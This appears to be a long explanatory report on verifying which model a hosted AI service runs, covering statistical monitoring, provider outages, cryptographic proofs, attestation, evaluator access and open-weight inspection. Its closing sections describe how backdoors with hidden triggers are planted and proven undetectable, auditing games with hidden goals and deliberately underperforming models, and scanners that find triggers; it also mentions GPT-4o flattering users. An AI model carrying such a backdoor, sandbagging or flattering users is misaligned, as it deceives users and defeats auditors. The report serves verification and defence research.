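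The researchers tested how small a change the method could detect by making 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They made these copies by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise. They scored each test on how well it separated altered copies from the originals, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, a set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

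The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so the difference in price is the firmer result. Tracking was also better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected when the researchers deleted one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions worked only once one in 16 was deleted, and Model Equality Testing only once half were. All three methods struggled to detect LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

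### Watching 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with the usual 5% threshold would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed, so they used a stricter rule. They compared each run of 24 readings with the 24 before it and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

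They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. About 150 of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that serve open-weight models, so the 92% share is not an estimate of how many of all changes happen to such models. Those companies averaged about 1.1 suspected changes per endpoint per year of observation, compared with about 0.3 for OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure combined. The lower figure is based on only three changes, and most of the observation time behind it was on OpenAI's endpoints.

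The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 37 came from new weights and how many from new hardware or software. In one case on Chutes, a hosting service, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens.

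The method also depends on the provider supplying log probabilities, which only 164 of 710 reachable endpoints on OpenRouter (23%) did. A provider could also treat the monitoring requests differently from others, or refuse them because they are so short. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

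### Monitoring without log probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature near 0, the service returns each of them about half the time. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and the service then always returns the same token.

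The auditor sends many one-token inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a baseline, and later send each prompt three more times to check for a change. If each prompt has two equally likely answers, all three answers to one prompt would agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

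On altered copies of small models, this method scored 0.9 on the same scale as before and cost $2.20 a year. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had started redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion. A customer who kept using the old name and didn't read the changelog could have missed the change.

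*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a third monitoring system, which compares the text of short replies. It sends 800 requests every few hours and adds up the evidence from successive checks before reporting a change. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, new serving software or quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a temperature cut from 0.7 to 0.6.

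When Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies serving the same version of Kimi K2 in November 2025, the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alarm at nearly every check. A host that spreads requests over different kinds of hardware could produce this pattern without changing the weights. In December their monitoring system correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, although the model was the same. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

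### The same name for a different system

These alarms leave open what a model's name refers to in the first place. In ordinary software, a security report can identify a program by its hash, a short code computed from the file, so anyone can check whether they have the same file. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted models lack an equivalent. They call a name *i* stable if it leads to the same configuration *s* on every occasion *c* within some context *C*, such as a period, a region or a group of users:

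*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*

Here *r* is the process that connects the name to a running system. The configuration includes the weights and anything else that could materially affect the behaviour under test, such as prompts, classifiers and hardware. A safety claim is "bound" to a particular system if the name is stable wherever people will rely on the claim. Otherwise it is "unbound", meaning that it may be true of the system someone tested, but nobody can later establish which system that was.

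Routine maintenance can make it unclear whether a claim about a hosted model still applies, even if the provider is honest. GPT-4o kept the same name while it was flattering users in April 2025, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their results still applied. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, it remained unclear which version had produced the images and which version xAI had deployed to fix the problem. An auditor who does not know which version is running cannot say whether an earlier certificate covers it.

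Ristea and Mavroudis tested system_fingerprint, the most detailed identifier they could find. OpenAI's API returns this label with each answer, and according to OpenAI's documentation, it identifies the configuration that served the request. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 readings of the label for six model names, keeping the prompt and all settings fixed. The number of distinct labels per name ranged from 37 for one dated version of GPT-4o to 223 for GPT-4.1. No label accounted for more than 18.8% of the readings for any name.

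The label is therefore useless as a version number, but a new label does not show that the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the label depends on, and the analysis covers only labels, not answers. The name gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different labels in those two months, although log probability tracking had flagged no change in that version between June and December 2025. The comparison is loose because the periods differ, but many of the labels may reflect ordinary differences between servers. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer API omits it.

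Besides technical proof from the provider, Ristea and Mavroudis propose having an outside auditor monitor the model with two sets of test questions. Anyone could repeat the public set, while the auditor would keep the other set private and change it regularly. If a provider tuned a new model to give the old answers to the public questions, the private ones could still reveal the change.

### Faults that providers found late

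Even providers miss changes on their own servers. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic accidentally began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this affected about 0.8% of requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

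Two more bugs appeared in late August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other sometimes excluded the most likely next token. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month, and it finished rolling back the last affected model on September 12. Its tests had missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

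An outside monitor would probably also have missed the routing fault in its first weeks. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

User complaints are also an imprecise way to detect model changes. In autumn 2025, people reported that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team (2025) found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. They found that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and removed it. They also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Part of the explanation was how people were using the tool. More sessions were running long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and each summary reduced performance.

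Similar problems continued into 2026. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI, published an account of garbled and repetitive output from its GLM-5 models during complex coding tasks under heavy load, as *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* reports. Anthropic had a second episode, this time in Claude Code itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes:

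- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. It told users about the change, and reversed it on April 7 after they objected.
- On March 26, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
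- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic did not reproduce the problems at first, either in its own use of the product or in its evaluations. The company says it was able to find the problems because users sent specific, repeatable examples. Monitoring the API would not have helped, because all three changes were in the software between the user and the API.

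## What can a provider prove about the model it runs?

A provider that cooperates can give customers much better evidence than they could collect on their own. The least demanding way to cooperate is to disclose how the service makes its random choices, and the most demanding is to attach a mathematical proof to each answer.

### Recomputing the answer

A service's random choices come from a program that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed series of numbers. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this to check hosted models. A common way to choose the next token is to give every candidate *i* its own random number *g*ᵢ and pick the candidate with the highest total:

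*z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

As before, *z*ᵢ is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature. A verifier who has the weights, the prompt, the seed and the settings can work out which token the provider should have returned, and then measure how far the returned token fell short:

*δ* = (*z*ᵥ + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (*z*ₚ + *T* × *g*ₚ)

Here *v* is the token the verifier computes and *p* is the one the provider returned. If they are the same, *δ* is zero. Suppose the verifier's token has a total of 2.50. If the returned token's total is 2.45, *δ* is 0.05, and a rounding difference could easily have changed which token was chosen. If the returned token's total is −1.50, *δ* is 4, which rounding can hardly explain. About one token in 1,000 from a faithful copy of Llama 3.1 8B had a *δ* above 0.12, while about one in 100 from a 4-bit copy had a *δ* above 1.04.

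A verifier can tell little from one token, because a slightly altered model still returns the expected token more than 95% of the time. The verifier therefore averages *δ* over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. With 300 tokens, the test scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit quantization, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting a quantized cache, which is a subtler change, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. DiFR needed a few thousand tokens to detect 8-bit models, which the rank test described earlier could not reliably detect.

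As with the earlier tests, allowing for a wide range of honest setups can hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from different graphics processors, the standard test could not detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 on a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, the test could detect the change with a few thousand tokens.

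The method requires no extra computation from the provider. The verifier runs the model once over the finished text, which is often three to five times faster than generating it because the computer can process all the tokens together. The verifier can also check only a small sample of answers, since a systematic fault affects most of them.

The test requires the provider to let customers set the random seed and to disclose how it uses the seed. At a temperature of zero, however, there is no randomness, so customers can run the test without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.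 Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A dishonest host could still pass such an audit by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

Customers of a proprietary model cannot use DiFR because the verifier needs the weights, but the model's developer can use it to look for faults in its own service. The researchers simulated a bug that picked one token in 100 at random from the top candidates, the same general kind of fault that put Thai characters into Claude's answers in 2025. On the Qwen model, averaging the deviations missed the mildest version, but a variant that counted only the largest deviations caught it with 10,000 tokens.

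### Fingerprints of the calculation

A verifier needs far fewer tokens if the provider also supplies some of the intermediate numbers from the model's calculation, called activations. Sending all of them would take too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Large values are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, so they stay nearly the same when an honest provider uses different hardware. The provider stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full set of activations from that layer.

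To check an answer, the verifier runs the same model over the text and compares the values. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Smaller differences in the remaining digits can also cause a failure. Honest runs across several graphics processors and software setups never had more than 28 mismatches, while runs with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67. The test made no errors in these trials, but Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be harder to detect.

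Karvonen and colleagues designed a competing fingerprint that shrinks the activations by multiplying them by a random matrix. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Both kinds of fingerprint show that the advertised model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A host could generate an answer with a cheaper model, process it with the advertised model and send a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to cheat, because the host still has to run the advertised model. But processing finished text takes less compute than generating it, so some of the incentive may remain. Combining fingerprints with the seed test would show that the advertised model also wrote the text.

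### A watermark that an auditor can read

DiFR and TOPLOC do not help a customer who has no access to the weights. A developer could instead give access once, before launch, to an auditor who would then check the public service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SUMMARK. It uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show alongside their answers.

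The auditor gives each model a secret list containing about 30% of its vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The final answers are unaffected. To test a summary, the auditor counts the listed words and computes:

*Z* = (*C* − *μ*) / *σ*

*C* is the count, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of the same length. Suppose genuine summaries of a certain length average 100 listed words, with a standard deviation of 8. A summary with 60 listed words gives *Z* = −5, so the claimed model probably did not write it.

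The researchers tested seven substitutions among four small models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. SUMMARK detected 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. Quantization was harder to detect for the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B. The test flagged its 8-bit version only 4% of the time on programming and 11% on mathematics.

A provider could also interfere with the watermark. Bilingual rewriting of the summaries lowered the average detection rate to 79%. When the researchers trained a substitute to imitate watermarked summaries, its forgeries passed the test up to 63% of the time. Or a provider could use the genuine model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer, which SUMMARK would not detect because it tests only the summary.

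### Hardware that reports what it runs

The secure hardware that Cai and colleagues recommended is called a trusted execution environment. It is a protected part of a processor that can run software the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can also produce a report of what it is running, which is called attestation.

When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of all the software it has loaded, and the hash can also cover the model's weights. A customer's device sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns that number and the hash in a message signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The device checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and then opens an encrypted connection into the protected environment. The customer never sees the weights, but someone trustworthy has to establish which model and software the expected hash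 stands for.

Attestation adds little to the cost of an answer. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors have supported it since the H100, Microsoft Azure rents out machines that use it, and Apple built a similar check into Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. An iPhone sends these requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation depends on particular graphics processors and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run large models.

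Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, firmware and resistance to tampering. Researchers have published attacks in which a person with physical access to a server recovers the keys that sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a false report that looks genuine. Chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from what these products protect against. That may be reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker, but here the threat may be the provider, which owns the servers or rents them from a company that does. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a provider hasn't made a mistake or casually substituted another model, but it is weaker evidence if the provider is willing to tamper with the servers.

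### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that ties the provider to those weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

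The verifier does not repeat the calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain one of the main tools, called sumcheck, which suits language models because most of their work consists of enormous sums. Suppose a provider claims that four numbers, 5, 7, 1 and 3, add up to 16. It sends the verifier a straight line that equals the sum of the first two numbers at *X* = 0 and the sum of the last two at *X* = 1:

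*f*(*X*) = 12 − 8*X*

The verifier checks that *f*(0) + *f*(1) = 12 + 4 = 16, then picks a random value, say *X* = 10, which gives *f*(10) = −68. The provider must then show that a shorter list adds up to −68. Each entry in the shorter list combines a number from the first half of the original list with the matching number from the second half, using the same *X*. The first entry is (1 − 10) × 5 + 10 × 1 = −35 and the second is (1 − 10) × 7 + 10 × 3 = −33, which add up to −68.

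If the provider falsely claimed a total of 17, it would need a different line. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a random *X* would almost certainly leave the provider with another false claim to defend. Each round halves the list, so a billion numbers take only about 30 rounds. At the end, the verifier checks a single value against the commitment. For steps that are not simple sums, the provider shows that each input appears with its output in a table fixed in advance.

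A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce. The provider has to account for every intermediate number, about 600 billion of them for one 16,384-token text on a 32-billion-weight model. Proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for.

The computation needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. A model makes one pass for each token it generates, so proving every pass of a 2,000-token answer would have taken about 18 days. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts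 the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Also in November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported proofs for a 32-billion-weight model that took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the text and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

| System | Largest model in a full reported proof | Reported proving time, one graphics processor | Proof size | Does it keep the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
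| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens per second, in batches | About 19 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |

According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the most likely continuation of a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof for the shorter reply still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where it stops. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and a proprietary model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models.

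Both systems replace the original model with a whole-number version, and the proof applies only to that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. For two Qwen3 models, exam scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. To prove its answers with Sable, a provider has to serve the whole-number version, accept this loss of accuracy, and give up some of the software that makes ordinary serving fast.

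Song tries to avoid this by proving the calculation that the provider ran, within a margin for rounding. His system, FlashProve-Next, also checks only a random sample of the work. If a share *σ* of the work is bad, *k* random checks find at least one bad piece with probability:

1 − (1 − *σ*)ᵏ

If half the work is bad, ten checks catch it 99.9% of the time. The default settings use 105 checks for each of three kinds of work, because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until it got a favourable sample. These settings guarantee detection only if at least half the work or half the tokens are bad, so a provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes more than six times as many checks. So far Song has produced full proofs only for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and each took 450 seconds. Song has also run development tests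 on larger models.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method with a similar tradeoff. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the output back to the input. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. However, one check gives much weaker evidence than a full proof, and it exposes some of the weights.

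Customers could also ask for full proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the answers arrive. With Sable, proving one answer in 100 would add roughly half as much computation as it takes to produce all the answers. If a provider had substituted another model for 10% of its answers, it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 such checks. An auditor comparing averages might need 10,000 answers to detect the same substitution.

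### What the proofs leave out

A proof about the weights covers only part of the service. For example, it could not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Song's system includes hidden prompts and hidden reasoning in the commitment, but leaves out external classifiers and any text that other models write. He suggests that providers could commit to those models separately. If a service reroutes a question to a weaker model, an honest provider's proof would identify the weaker model, but would not explain why the classifier flagged the question.

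Attestation can cover more of the service than a cryptographic proof. The hash covers whatever software the protected machine loads, which can include the prompt, the classifiers and the router if they all run there. Secure hardware may therefore be the better choice for a provider that wants customers to know about every layer, even though a cryptographic proof gives a stronger guarantee about the weights.

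If today's answer and last month's match the same commitment, the customer knows that the weights have not changed, without monitoring the service for months. But no proof of this kind establishes that the weights are safe. If a developer trained a model to flatter its users or write insecure code, the proof would only confirm that this model gave the bad answer. If the model is proprietary, the customer also cannot learn from the commitment what the model is.

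### What evaluators can see

The results of a safety test depend on how much access the developer gives the tester. Ordinary customers have black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the replies. Suppose a tester with this access asks about a dangerous pathogen and gets a refusal. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but refuse to share it, or a classifier may have blocked the exchange. The tester can't tell which, and the difference matters because a jailbreak might get past a refusal but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

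Some evaluators get more access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, versions of their systems with some or all safeguards switched off. They also shared early versions and internal documents about how the safeguards worked. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, could read the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which users see only in summary. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about how it had trained the model.

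What an evaluator can learn depends on the kind of access they have. They can test a version without safeguards to see what the model can do if the safeguards fail, and the complete service to see how hard it is to make them fail. The model's reasoning can reveal that it recognised a test, and internal documents can show whether the developer trained the model in a way that would make its reasoning misleading. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. With the weights, an auditor could examine the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not show in ordinary use. Developers have reason to refuse wider access, because it makes leaks of the weights or customers' data more likely. Unless a law requires an audit, the developer decides who gets access, for how long, and sometimes what they may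 publish.

Early access is also a problem because the developer may keep changing the model, its prompt or its classifiers after the evaluators have finished. Ristea and Mavroudis would call the result unbound, because nobody outside the company can then show that it applies to the system on sale. Evaluators can repeat some tests on the public service, but not those that depended on switching the safeguards off.

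An evaluator could record the commitment to the weights it tested, and the developer could later prove that its public answers come from the same weights. This would work even if the evaluator had tested the model without safeguards, as long as the safeguards were separate classifiers and not trained into the model. The evaluator would still need attestation or new tests to find out whether those classifiers were running.

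## What can be checked when the weights are public?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine it for as long as they like without asking the developer, whereas evaluators of a proprietary model see what its developer chooses to show them.

### A file that stays the same

The simplest check is to hash the downloaded file and compare the result with the hash the developer published. If they match, the user has the developer's exact weights, because changing even one weight changes the hash and, with a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash. This check needs no test questions or statistics. It also catches changes that are hard to detect from outside, such as the light fine-tuning that was difficult to find by tracking log probabilities.

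The user still needs to get the expected hash from a trustworthy source, because someone who uploads an altered model under a familiar name can publish the altered file's hash with it. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a study of deliberate tampering, recommends checking a model's signed history as well as its hash, and not relying on benchmark scores alone. Quantizing a model also creates a new file with a new hash. A user who downloads a stranger's 4-bit copy can use the hash to confirm which copy it is, but not that it was made from the genuine weights.

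A developer can't change or retire a file that someone has already downloaded, so test results stay useful after an update. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and, according to SemiAnalysis, GLM-5.3 on August 14. Results from testing GLM-5.2 in July still describe a model that others can obtain. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the file's hash as binding a claim about the weights to those weights.

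### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI chose the 8-bit version over the 16-bit original because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. It also used the settings Z.ai recommends, including the temperature and system prompt.

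A badly configured copy can make a good model look weak. To check for this, and to confirm that the lower precision did little harm, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It reproduced both results, which is good evidence against a serious error, though a small one could have gone unnoticed. Anyone repeating an evaluation needs the settings as well as the weights, because settings can affect scores considerably. On three other mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

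CAISI could then check Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8. CAISI keeps PortBench private, which helps keep its tasks out of training data but also prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Outsiders can repeat the tests that are public, such as GPQA-Diamond.

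CAISI accessed OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. To measure the full abilities of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, it used versions with the external safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. Another laboratory with enough hardware could repeat the public tests on GLM-5.2, but it would need the companies' help to repeat them on the versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that CAISI used.

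CAISI did not test Z.ai's API or any third-party host. It warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Its findings, including which requests GLM-5.2 refuses, therefore apply most directly to people who run the weights themselves.

### Examining the internals

People who have a model's weights can also record its internal activity as it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German when a fixed sequence appears in the prompt. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, and turning off certain features suppressed the language switch. However, the researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and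 without it.

Auditing games are a harder test, in which one team trains a hidden goal or behaviour into a model and other teams try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) cites a game in which three of four teams found a hidden goal, and another in which black-box access was not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites research in which sparse autoencoders could recover hidden objectives, while direct questioning never recovered them under realistic conditions. Access to the weights clearly helps, but researchers had planted all these behaviours and so knew there was something to find.

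### Expensive hardware and missing data

Few users could repeat what CAISI did. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). The 8-bit version is about half that size. An Nvidia H200, one of the processors CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the 8-bit weights alone takes at least six. Many users therefore rent the model from a third-party host. They can hash the public file but not the copy the host has loaded, so they still depend on statistical tests or on proof from the host.

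Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so users also can't search it for planted examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models. The programme focused on inspecting finished models because organisations that get models from vendors or public repositories can often see little or none of the original training data.

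### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless example. A model correctly says that the capital of Peru is Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. But if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with whatever the user suggested. The phrase is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly six billion billion sequences of that length, so a tester is unlikely to guess it.

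The possibility worries governments as well as researchers. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese models widely, and warned that the models' behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and used the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans.

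In one construction, the company adds a routine that treats part of each application as a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the routine changes the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered and original models disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It applies to any classifier that the bank can test only by sending inputs, as with a hosted model. Someone with the weights might still notice the extra routine, because it is not disguised.

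Another construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, which approves or refuses an application *x* according to the sign of this sum:

Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random, then fits the weights *w*ᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a subtly different distribution, built around a secret key. Adding the key to any application moves every *g*ᵢ · *x* by close to a half, give or take a whole number. Moving a cosine by half a cycle reverses its sign:

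cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*)

Every term in the sum therefore changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If that is true, no efficient test can distinguish the rigged random numbers from genuine ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe this result as a proof of concept. Their method leaves the random numbers unchanged after they are drawn, whereas developers of language models usually keep adjusting the weights during training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness: someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the lattice-based model even more effectively than inputs made with the key.

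Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction avoids this weakness and covers deeper networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably tell a network with a backdoor from one without. But the construction works only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the later layers don't magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. They also cite a 2024 result that covers some language models, but it relies on cryptography that is far too inefficient for practical use.

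*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern trained networks, but undetectability is a conjecture for these networks. The 2022 proofs do not carry over directly because nobody knows the exact distribution of weights that honest training produces. The theory therefore rules out an inspection method that could clear every possible model of backdoors, but it does not show that a backdoor in an ordinary language model would be undetectable.

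Khilar gives a reason why real backdoors may be easier to find than those in the proofs, which assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who instead trains a model on poisoned examples needs a trigger that the model can learn, and some theoretical work suggests that an inspector with the weights could reconstruct the trigger.

### Searching language models for triggers

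*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that searches for backdoor triggers without being given them in advance. The researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner therefore gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what it writes under 510 combinations of settings. It then tests recurring fragments of this text as possible triggers, looking for ones that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt and that make its answers less random and very different from usual.

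Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor scanner that needs the model's files, so it can't check a proprietary model through an API. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

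Triggers that are not fixed phrases may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The test used simple sampling rather than the full scanner, and only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues left variable triggers and attackers who adapt to the scanner for later research.

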